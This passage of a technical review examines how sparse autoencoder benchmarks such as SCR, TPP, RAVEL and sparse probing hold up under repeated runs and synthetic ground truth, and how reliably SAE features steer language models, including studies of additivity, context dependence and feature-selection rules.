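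Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the few features most relevant to a concept, separated the designs less clearly. Matryoshka was best or nearly best at the usual L0, but ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest when the classifier could use only one feature. The unlearning test clamps biology features to negative values and measures how much accuracy the model loses on questions about dangerous biology, while keeping at least 99% accuracy on other subjects. ReLU SAEs did about as well as the others on this test. It used the only question set that Gemma-2-2B could answer well enough. In an update on the project's website, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing, Gated and JumpReLU were often hard to tell apart.

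Matryoshka's lead was clearest at 65,000 features and may disappear in smaller dictionaries. As width grew, absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka, while SCR scores fell in most designs but rose in Matryoshka. The SCR test ablates a fixed number of features, which is a smaller share of a wider SAE's dictionary. This could explain the falling scores, but the decline persisted when the researchers varied the number of ablated features. In that analysis, ReLU SAEs also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 features, although their scores remained the lowest.

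Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often not the best design. It also had no SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts too weakly. Training details can also change the rankings. In an early version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs showed relatively little absorption, but they showed the most after the researchers improved the training method. The researchers think a large number of unused features caused the earlier result.

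SAEs for a randomly initialized Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs for the trained model, which suggests a problem with the metric. Karvonen and colleagues warned against comparing the two, because the random model's probes were less accurate to begin with.

### Repeating a test on the same SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of the suite's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 tasks. Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, changing only the random seed.

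If s is the standard deviation across these runs, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. This threshold is the standard deviation of the difference between two scores, √2·s, multiplied by 2.78. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. For SCR and TPP, the table gives the number of ablated features in brackets.

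| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, Iso | 0.736 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
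| SCR (10) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR (20) | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR (500) | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP (10) | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP (20) | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP (500) | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 20 ablated features, the setting in SAEBench's main results, the smallest reliable difference on TPP is larger than the SAE's entire score. Averaging three runs per SAE would lower the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3. (Chanin gives 1.6, which doesn't follow from his formula.)

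RAVEL's overall score is the average of Cause, which measures how often an edit changes the target attribute, and Iso, which measures how well the edit leaves other attributes unchanged. The average varies much less between runs than either score does, so their errors must nearly cancel. When Cause is higher in a run, Iso is lower. One run is therefore enough to compare SAEs on the overall score, but not on side effects alone.

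### Comparing scores with known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested for this using synthetic activations from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench*, which are built from 16,384 known directions, many of them arranged in hierarchies of general and specific concepts. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each, using five designs at seven values of L0. He matched each SAE's decoder directions to the true ones and calculated their average cosine. A good benchmark should rank the SAEs in an order similar to the one given by this average.

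| Measure | Rank correlation, 10 ablated features | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

When the test ablated few features, SCR scores were higher for SAEs whose features better matched the true directions, but when it ablated many, worse SAEs scored higher. Even with 10 ablated features, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores with 10 ablated features were unrelated to how well the directions matched, and had a correlation of −0.69 with how accurately the features fired. Their correlation with how well the directions matched was higher, at 0.42, when the test used concepts that the SAE was too narrow to be expected to learn.

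For single concepts, sparse probing had correlations between 0.49 and 0.76, but it did not distinguish well between good SAEs. With 16 features, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, even though their average cosines with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin then changed how often the synthetic concepts occurred and how much their strengths varied. Across these variants, SCR's correlation at 10 ablated features ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so chance could account for much of the range. TPP did better, with correlations of 0.65–0.77, but this calculation included a perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones. Chanin could not test RAVEL or automated interpretability this way, because RAVEL needs a real language model and automated interpretability needs real text.

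### Following scores through training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 28 checkpoints. TPP with 50 or more ablated features fell during training for all four SAEs. SCR with 10 ablated features fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Scores for 113-task sparse probing, RAVEL overall and automated interpretability all rose.

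The fall in SCR and TPP scores during training, which Chanin treats as a failure of the measures, is weaker evidence against them than the synthetic results are. Longer training might really make concepts harder to isolate. Ghosh and colleagues frequently found less absorption in SAEs trained on 5–50 million tokens than in their reference SAEs trained on 500 million.

To test whether each measure could distinguish the four SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between their scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4–6.6 for the 113-task sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL's overall score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. It was 3.5–3.9 for SCR with up to 20 ablated features, so SCR can distinguish very different designs, though this doesn't show that it ranks them correctly. For TPP with 10 ablated features, the ratio was at most 1.6.

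In a harder test, Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design three times each. The versions differed only in how many cut-offs they used at each training step. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated them: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two settings of the 113-task sparse probing, and RAVEL's overall score. For SCR with 10 ablated features, the version explained 9% of the variance in scores, while the training seed explained 45%.

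### The verdict and the tests that remain

Chanin advises researchers not to use SCR or TPP. He recommends reporting reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score, but not its Cause or Iso scores separately. He did not audit the absorption or unlearning tests.

Most of the recommended measures can't detect whether edits work. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE, so that features still activated at the right times but pointed in the wrong directions.

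| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR (10) | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP (10) | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Steering any feature of the SAE with the shuffled decoder would push the model towards the wrong concept, but sparse probing and automated interpretability can't detect this because they use only the encoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, 2026) also showed that SAEs trained on random networks can score about as well on automated interpretability as SAEs trained on trained networks. SCR and TPP detect the shuffled decoder, but that doesn't make them reliable for comparing working SAEs. Without them, RAVEL is the only recommended measure that tests edits.

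The maintainers of SAEBench do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Version 0.6.0 of their software, which predates it, added the 113-task sparse probing and kept SCR and TPP (SAE Bench, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*). Researchers have continued to use the criticized measures. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), published six months after the audit, includes both SCR and TPP.

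### Which published advantages survive?

The table sorts the published advantages of nested and orthogonal designs by the measures behind them.

| Design | Advantages measured by SCR or TPP | Advantages measured in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | cleaner ablations, SCR rising with width | less absorption, higher RAVEL score, slightly better sparse probing |
| Balance Matryoshka | higher TPP than standard Matryoshka | less splitting, better probing with few features |
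| OrtSAE | small gains on both | less absorption and composition |
| C²R | gains on both | less absorption, fewer unused features |
| Tree SAE and KronSAE | none | less absorption than TopK |
| Penalty on dot products, with a retrained language model | none | more successful name swaps |

Less feature absorption is the most common remaining advantage, but the absorption test doesn't measure the side effects of edits. When the language model is left unchanged, Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL is the main remaining evidence that either family makes edits cleaner. OrtSAE and C²R showed no gain on RAVEL.

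The audit may also explain why heavier inner weights in balance Matryoshka SAEs improved SCR but not TPP. If neither test reliably tracks SAE quality, we have no reason to expect their results to agree.

### How large are the gains compared with the noise?

In Jin and colleagues' comparison, OrtSAE beat BatchTopK on TPP by 0.0016. This gain is within the noise, because the smallest reliable difference on TPP is at least 0.004 at every number of ablated features Chanin tested. Matryoshka's TPP lead of 0.033 over BatchTopK would be reliable with five or fewer ablated features, but not with 10 or more.

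The SCR gains were larger. Matryoshka led BatchTopK by 0.082 and OrtSAE led it by 0.051, both above the threshold of 0.031 for 10 or 20 ablated features. The 30–40% margin in SAEBench also looks too large to be noise, since it would be 0.08–0.11 on a score of 0.263, which Chanin's Gemma Scope SAE reached with 20 ablated features. The synthetic tests still found a positive correlation between SCR and SAE quality at that setting, so Matryoshka's lead may reflect a real difference. But SCR can't measure how much better Matryoshka's edits are, because it ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones.

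By contrast, OrtSAE's original paper reported an SCR gain of 6%, which would be only about 0.01–0.02 on scores like these. These thresholds are approximate because the noise varied by up to about a factor of two across the SAEs Chanin tested.

In Zhu and colleagues' results, JumpReLU beat TopK on SCR at all eight layers tested, by 0.01–0.03. None of these gaps is reliable alone, but their average of 0.019 is above the threshold of about 0.011 for a reliable difference across eight independent comparisons. The difference still may not come from the designs themselves, since the JumpReLU SAEs used settings from earlier work.

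Repeating a test on one SAE also does not measure the variation between training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs with five seeds each, using 50 million tokens of rescaled Gemma-2-2B activations. One group had an average RAVEL score of 0.717 with a standard deviation of 0.009, about nine times the noise that Chanin measured by repeating the test. By his formula, a difference between two such SAEs, each trained once, would need to be about 0.035 instead of 0.004 to be detectable. This may explain why Ghosh and colleagues did not see RAVEL scores improve steadily with more training data, while Chanin did when he followed single SAEs through training.

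Matryoshka's RAVEL lead held across a range of L0 values, so it is less likely to be the result of a lucky training run. However, SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers only three attributes each for cities and Nobel laureates. Its trained mask also selects features in groups, so a high score doesn't require any single feature to be modular.

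## Do features that look separate stay separate when they are steered?

Mueller and colleagues tested single features instead of groups. They first checked that SAE features looked separate by observational measures, then steered one feature per concept and recorded the effect on the other concepts.

### Sentences with known concepts

The 382,459 training sentences come from a grammar that fills templates with words that fit four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific.

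The researchers correlated two concepts by repeating training sentences that contain both. The main experiments used positive sentiment and the science domain, with correlations from 0 to 1. The concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that had merged them would do worse there.

They trained ReLU, TopK and SpADE SAEs on the middle layer of Pythia-70M and of Gemma-2-2B. They also trained sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of sentences, on the last layer. Probes trained on the labels served as a supervised comparison.

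### The features look separate

Probes tracked the concepts best until the training correlation reached 0.9, when their scores dropped sharply. Sparse shift and TopK were the best of the SAEs trained on these sentences. Published SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well, so detecting these concepts didn't require special training data. The pattern was similar when the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead, except that the published SAEs were much better at detecting past tense.

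All the SAE designs had high disentanglement, meaning that most features that helped predict any concept helped predict only one. (The paper's appendix gives the correct formula for this score, so the result doesn't come from the misprint described earlier.) The models' raw activations scored lower. Completeness was low in every design because each concept was spread over several features. A probe limited to a few features generally needed about ten before its performance leveled off, and with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50.

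Mueller and colleagues predicted from these scores that steering one feature out of ten might be too weak to change its own concept, but should not change other concepts.

### Steering changes other concepts too

In the experiment, steering a feature generally raised the log-odds of its own concept, but it also changed the log-odds of many unrelated concepts. The table gives the average over all concepts, with the best single case in brackets.

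| Design | Training correlation | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Independence, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.76 (1.25) |
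| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.72 (1.21) |

A selectivity of 0.29 means only about 22% of the total measured change fell on the target. For TopK on Pythia-70M at a correlation of 0.1, the share was about 46%. These figures somewhat overstate the side effects, because the sum includes every value of every other concept. If steering past tense makes a sentence more passive, it also makes it less active, and the sum counts both changes. A feature that changed all 11 values equally would score about 0.13, so even the ReLU features changed their targets more than they changed the other values on average.

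The table doesn't isolate the effect of the designs. About half of all features in the ReLU SAEs were active at a time, compared with 2.4% of TopK features on Pythia-70M and 0.6% on Gemma-2-2B. TopK's lead could therefore come from its greater sparsity rather than its activation function. Sparse shift autoencoders were also edited at a different layer, though the other designs tended to do worse at that layer in pilot experiments. The steering table doesn't include SpADE.

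Correlation in the training data doesn't explain the side effects either. Average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. Both cases use the same language model, so much of the overlap may come from how that model uses the directions. Complete correlation did seem to matter in sample texts. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-2B towards science with a TopK SAE trained on uncorrelated data, a fairy-tale opening turned into a story about a girl with a genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on fully correlated data, the girl had a heart condition and was also "brave".

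Each probe used to measure the effects was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others, so the probes did not mix up concepts in ordinary sentences. But clamping a feature to five times its training maximum can produce activations unlike any the probes were trained on. Steering with random directions of the same size would show how much of the measured side effect is specific to SAE features.

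Another possible explanation is that the feature most correlated with a concept is a poor one to steer. Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the probes. These features had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

### Why additive effects can still be unselective

The researchers next steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the training maximum. They predicted the combined effect by adding the two separate effects. For the science domain and positive sentiment, R² between the predicted and actual effects was 0.98 to 1.00 for every design, model and correlation in the steering table. The features barely interacted, although each one affected several concepts.

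A linear example shows how two features can have orthogonal directions and still not stay separate when steered. Suppose the tense feature has direction (1, 0) and the sentiment feature (0, 1). Suppose also that changing the activation by (a, b) changes the model's tense readout by a + 0.5b and its sentiment readout by a + b.

| Edit | Change in activation | Change in tense | Change in sentiment |
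|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the tense feature by 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Steer the sentiment feature by 2 | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Steer both | (2, 2) | 3 | 4 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the effects are additive. But the tense feature changes sentiment as much as it changes tense.

The same holds in more dimensions. Let φ be any later quantity, such as the log-odds of positive sentiment. For a small edit that adds α times the direction f₁, Duan approximates the change in φ as

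α · ∇φ · f₁

where ∇φ is the gradient of φ with respect to the activation. Adding β times a second direction f₂ contributes β · ∇φ · f₂, and the two contributions add up whatever the gradient is. The first term that can break additivity is

αβ · f₁ᵀHf₂

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. Additivity requires this interaction term to be small. Selectivity requires ∇φ · f₁ to be small for every concept that the edit should leave alone, which is a separate condition.

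Additivity still lets an experimenter cancel side effects. In the example, steering the tense feature by 4 and the sentiment feature by −4 changes tense by 2 and leaves sentiment unchanged. This takes a larger edit than steering tense alone, and it cancels only the side effects that someone has measured. Mueller and colleagues did not try combining edits in this way.

Part of their additivity result follows from the setup. The sparse shift edits and the probes both used the last layer, and adding two fixed vectors to a linear probe's input always changes its raw score by the sum of their separate effects. For the other designs, several layers lie between the edit and the probe, so additivity is more informative there. One possible explanation is that the residual stream carries the edit forward largely intact and the later layers' responses to it are small or roughly linear.

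### What this means for orthogonal directions

The two decoder directions in the example are already perpendicular, so an orthogonality penalty would not correct anything. The side effect comes from the angle between the tense feature's direction and the direction the model uses to compute sentiment. An SAE loss that contains only activations and decoder directions does not account for the sentiment direction.

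Mueller and colleagues draw a similar but more cautious conclusion. They write that designs optimized for orthogonality may not recover independent mechanisms, and suggest training directly for independence under edits. They did not test any SAE with an orthogonality penalty, but their result fits the RAVEL scores of OrtSAE and C²R, two methods that spread decoder directions apart without improving edits.

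The experiment was designed to find out when steering fails, not how often it fails in practice. It covers four concepts, all categories, in sentences from a grammar far narrower than the text SAEs normally train on. The steering table also leaves out the published SAEs, so it doesn't show how selective the features of SAEs trained on ordinary text would be.

### When combined edits stop adding up

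Steering effects are not always additive when an experimenter combines more features or measures the model's answers. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features in Llama-3.1 8B. It measured the model's overall response to 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

A model of the features' individual effects ranked new combinations with a fidelity of 0.59. Adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.78 and lowered the estimated remaining error on new combinations from 0.64 to 0.39. The results varied between subject areas. Some interaction is expected even if the edits' effects on log-odds add together, because the chosen answer changes only when another option overtakes it, so two edits that are each too weak to change an answer can change it together.

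A more extreme failure comes from Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis in the title holds that directions in activation space correspond to the concepts a network uses. In one common version, adding two directions combines their concepts, and scaling a direction changes only the concept's intensity. Hewitt used gradient descent to find counterexamples to both parts:

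- Two steering vectors each steer the model towards their own task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.
- A single vector steers towards four different tasks, one at a time, depending on the strength. One of the tasks is to write responses with negative sentiment.

These counterexamples are compatible with the additivity that Mueller and colleagues found. Hewitt optimized the vectors to behave this way, while Mueller and colleagues took directions from SAEs, whose training objective has no term for the effect of adding two directions. The interaction term f₁ᵀHf₂ can be close to zero for one pair of directions and large for another. The two studies also used different steering strengths, tasks and measures of success. Because the counterexamples were found by a search, they show that additivity can fail badly but not how often it fails for SAE features.

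Hewitt sees no reason to call SAE directions more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent, which he notes steer better. He accepts that some directions may really be linear, but his results rule out treating additivity as a general property of language models. Anyone combining two edits should therefore test them together at the strengths they intend to use.

### Does a feature do the same thing in every context?

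Mueller and colleagues averaged the effects they measured over sentences, which can hide variation between contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this variation in SAEs with about 65,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in all the output logits as a vector. Both the edited and the unedited run used the SAE's reconstruction, so they differed only in the ablated feature.

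To test whether a feature always pushes the output in the same direction, they averaged the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of contexts. Duan's signed stability is similar but compares each vector with the mean. When no single direction fit, they looked for other patterns, such as two opposite directions or variation confined to a few dimensions.

One group of features came from RAVEL's trained mask, which had selected them for changing a city's country. The next table covers those with at least eight usable contexts.

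| Pattern of effects | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Two opposite directions or several separate ones | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Some low-dimensional structure | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No pattern supported | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Number of features | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Even after excluding the features in the "no pattern supported" row, fewer than 2% of the remaining features in any design had one consistent direction. The exact shares depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. Judging by these results, removing a feature for France might make the model favor another country in one sentence and another language in the next, depending on the grammar and phrasing.

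They also studied features that were active in at least 90% of the examples of a task where the prompt supplies the answer. In one task, the model sees a random sequence of words again and has to copy the word that followed it earlier. In another, it applies made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". Of 239 features selected across four tasks and three designs, only three had one consistent direction and three had low-dimensional structure. The rest had diffuse effects or no supported pattern.

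The model still relied on many of these features. On a task of picking the label that went with certain trigger words, ablating nine TopK features together lowered its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A copying feature should not have a fixed effect on the logits. If it helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, removing it should lower a different logit each time. Such a feature could fail this test even if its function is consistent. But it would be a poor choice for ordinary steering, which adds the same vector in every context.

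A feature tied to a fixed concept can change different logits in different contexts and still affect the concept consistently. For example, a sentiment feature might make every text more positive by promoting "delicious" in a restaurant review and "thrilling" in a film review. Hoang and colleagues would record two different directions, while a sentiment probe could record the same change both times. Their results therefore show that a feature's effect on particular words is hard to predict from one context to another, but they are weaker evidence about its effect on the concept.

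Nesting also did not appear to make effects more consistent in this comparison. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on RAVEL in SAEBench, but TopK had slightly larger shares of features with one direction or low-dimensional structure. This is weak evidence about the designs, because the mask selected a different set of features in each SAE and all the SAEs came from one layer of one model.

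## Does the choice of feature matter more than the choice of design?

An edit can work poorly because the dictionary is poor or because the wrong feature was chosen from a good one. Mueller and colleagues mostly steered the feature that correlated best with each concept, which assumes that a feature that detects a concept well will also produce it well when steered. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the same feature rarely does both well.

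### Detecting a concept and producing it

The experiment used a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, taken from Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features. The tokens a feature promotes were defined as the 20 with the highest logits when its decoder direction was treated as the model's final activation.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score comes from a run on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature's value raised very high. Take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If it has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

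support = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = support after the edit − support before it

For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is close to 1, so the output score is roughly the probability of one of the feature's own tokens after the edit.

In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few features in any layer scored high on both. A layer 8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features with high scores on both often promoted a word that goes with their main token. For example,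 steering with a "contact" feature made the model repeat "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and measured steering on Gemma-2-9B with the AxBench score, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Lowest output score kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

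They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported for the same layers. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

The averages also cover only the features that pass the filter. In the random sample, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, and filtering doesn't help an experimenter who needs a concept whose feature was removed. Because the score depends on particular tokens, it may also favor features for single words over features for broad ideas. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) notes that existing selection criteria don't generally distinguish between these two kinds of features.

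### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 features each, covering five designs, six L0 values from about 50 to 820, and a middle layer from each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE, they separately averaged the automated interpretability scores and the AxBench scores of 100 random features.

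Kendall's coefficient for the two rankings was 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the scores agreed on about 65% of pairs.

| Group | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.39 |
| ReLU | 0.36 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 |
| Gated | −0.20 |
| L0 of 50 | 0.54 |
| L0 of 80 | 0.35 |
| L0 of 160 | 0.18 |
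| L0 of 320 | 0.18 |
| L0 of 520 | −0.22 |
| L0 of 820 | −0.05 |

The differences between groups are uncertain, since each group has only 15 or 18 SAEs and mixes three language models. The confidence interval for Gated, for example, runs from −0.55 to 0.19. Sparsity may explain part of the overall link between interpretability and steering. SAEs that reconstructed activations better tended to have less interpretable features and steer slightly worse, which would be expected if sparser SAEs did better on both. Among SAEs with similar L0, the average coefficient was only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero.

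Picking the most interpretable features within an SAE didn't help much either. Steering with only the top 10% of features by interpretability lowered the average steering score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B.

### Selecting by token confidence

Wang and colleagues proposed a selection rule that doesn't use a feature's meaning at all. They raise one feature on a neutral prompt and record the change in

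C = −log(probability of the most likely next token)

If the top token's probability goes from 0.2 to 0.6, C falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. Features with large changes in either direction are candidates. The researchers ran the steering test on several sets of candidates, some with only one feature, and kept the best set for each SAE.

The next table averages their steering scores over the three language models.

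| Design | No selection | Selection by output score | Selection by token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.163 | 0.289 | 0.444 |
| Gated | 0.124 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| JumpReLU | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.315 |
| ReLU | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.346 |
| TopK | 0.169 | 0.256 | 0.309 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, which is the difference between two percentages. Token confidence raised the unselected scores by an average of 127.6%, and the output score raised them by 75.1%. Compared directly, token confidence scored 41% higher than the output score on Gemma-2-2B, 37% higher on Qwen-2.5-3B and 13% higher on Gemma-2-9B. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of design and model, including Gemma-2-9B with Gated SAEs, where it reached 0.389, compared with 0.143 for token confidence.

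Even these gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose each SAE's best set after seeing its steering scores, and the best of several noisy averages tends to be higher than its true value. They used sets of the same size for the output score, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they also chose the best of several sets there.

After selection, the link between interpretability and steering nearly vanished, with a coefficient of 0.08 and a confidence interval that included zero. TopK was an exception, at 0.47. But the interpretability score was still based on the original 100 random features, while the steering score now came from a few selected ones, so a low coefficient doesn't show that the selected features were hard to interpret. Smaller sets also make the steering scores noisier, which would weaken any correlation.

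Some high steering scores may come from vague descriptions. One feature with a steering score of 1.32 was described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", which fits almost any text. A language model that rates whether the output contains such a concept will usually say it does. By contrast, a feature for the symbol pi had a perfect interpretability score but a steering score of 0.

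### Why correlation is a poor guide to an edit

Guo and colleagues explain why observing a feature can't generally reveal what editing it will do. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal in ordinary text, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly and suggests that raising that entry by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the edit doesn't change the output. More text of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two entries would still always be equal.

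Their proof extends this to any score based only on natural activations and outputs. If an edit moves the activation in a direction along which the data never vary, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The model's gradient supplies the missing information. Multiplying it by the edit and averaging over prompts gives an estimate of the effect, called the attribution. This takes one backward pass per prompt.

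The researchers tested this on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition, with one SAE each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For features chosen by a statistical importance test, the attribution was typically only 3–5% of the effect that a probe implied. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance partly because it read only the last token, where many features never fired. In those cases it predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

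Attribution was also better at identifying the feature with the largest steering effect, ranking it first in 16 of 28 groups of candidates, compared with three for the importance test and one for the probe. But attribution's estimates are reliable only for moderate edits. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the strength Mueller and colleagues used, the estimates were off by more than half for most features.

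### Adding a feature's neighbors

Selection can also fail when it evaluates each feature separately. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with a hundred or more features, ranked by how differently the features respond to desired and undesired texts. When the researchers kept the top 50 of 100 features and replaced the rest with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, some of the new sets steered better than the original 100.

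They suspected that only some of a split concept's features rank highly. Their method keeps the highest-ranked features and fills the remaining places with the features whose decoder directions are most similar to those of the kept features. It gives less similar additions smaller weights.

Adding neighbors raised the success rate for all four ranking methods on all three tasks with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in making Llama-2-7B's text less toxic. The choice of ranking method mattered much more. On the sentiment task with Llama-2-7B, the four methods' success rates without neighbors ranged from 45% to 66%.

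Features with similar directions don't always represent similar concepts. A feature for strong anger had sensible neighbors, such as profanity, with cosines of about 0.2, but a feature for medical test results had a neighbor for punctuation marks with a cosine of 0.44. Liu and colleagues checked that the text stayed fluent but did not measure whether the extra features changed unrelated concepts.

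### Can we pick features with fewer side effects?

The rules covered so far select for features with a strong effect. Duan instead looked for features with consistent effects and few side effects. Besides the geometric measures described earlier, his predictors included how often a feature fires, which features fire with it, and how directly it affects the output logits.

Across his four models, predictions from all these statistics together had rank correlations of 0.40–0.59 with signed stability and 0.38–0.63 with the number of later features changed. In Gemma-2-2B, the length of the feature's encoder weights was the most useful single statistic, ahead of crowding and the effect on the logits.

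The table gives his screening results for groups of 25 to 32 features predicted to be clean or messy. The predictions used geometry alone for GPT-2 Small and all the statistics for the other models. Higher stability and fewer changed features are better.

| Model | SAE design | Stability, clean and messy | Later features changed per unit of effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | ReLU | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
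| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.682, 0.707 (within chance) |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | 0.174, 0.214 (within chance) | 0.433, 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | 0.220, 0.212 (within chance) | 0.209, 0.281 |

Screening improved both side effects and stability only in GPT-2 Small. When Duan doubled the steering strength in that model, the advantage in side effects faded but the advantage in stability remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clean features changed 26% fewer later features per unit of effect. In Gemma-2-2B, they changed 4% fewer and did no better than randomly chosen features (0.433 and 0.434), so screening only helped avoid the worst features.

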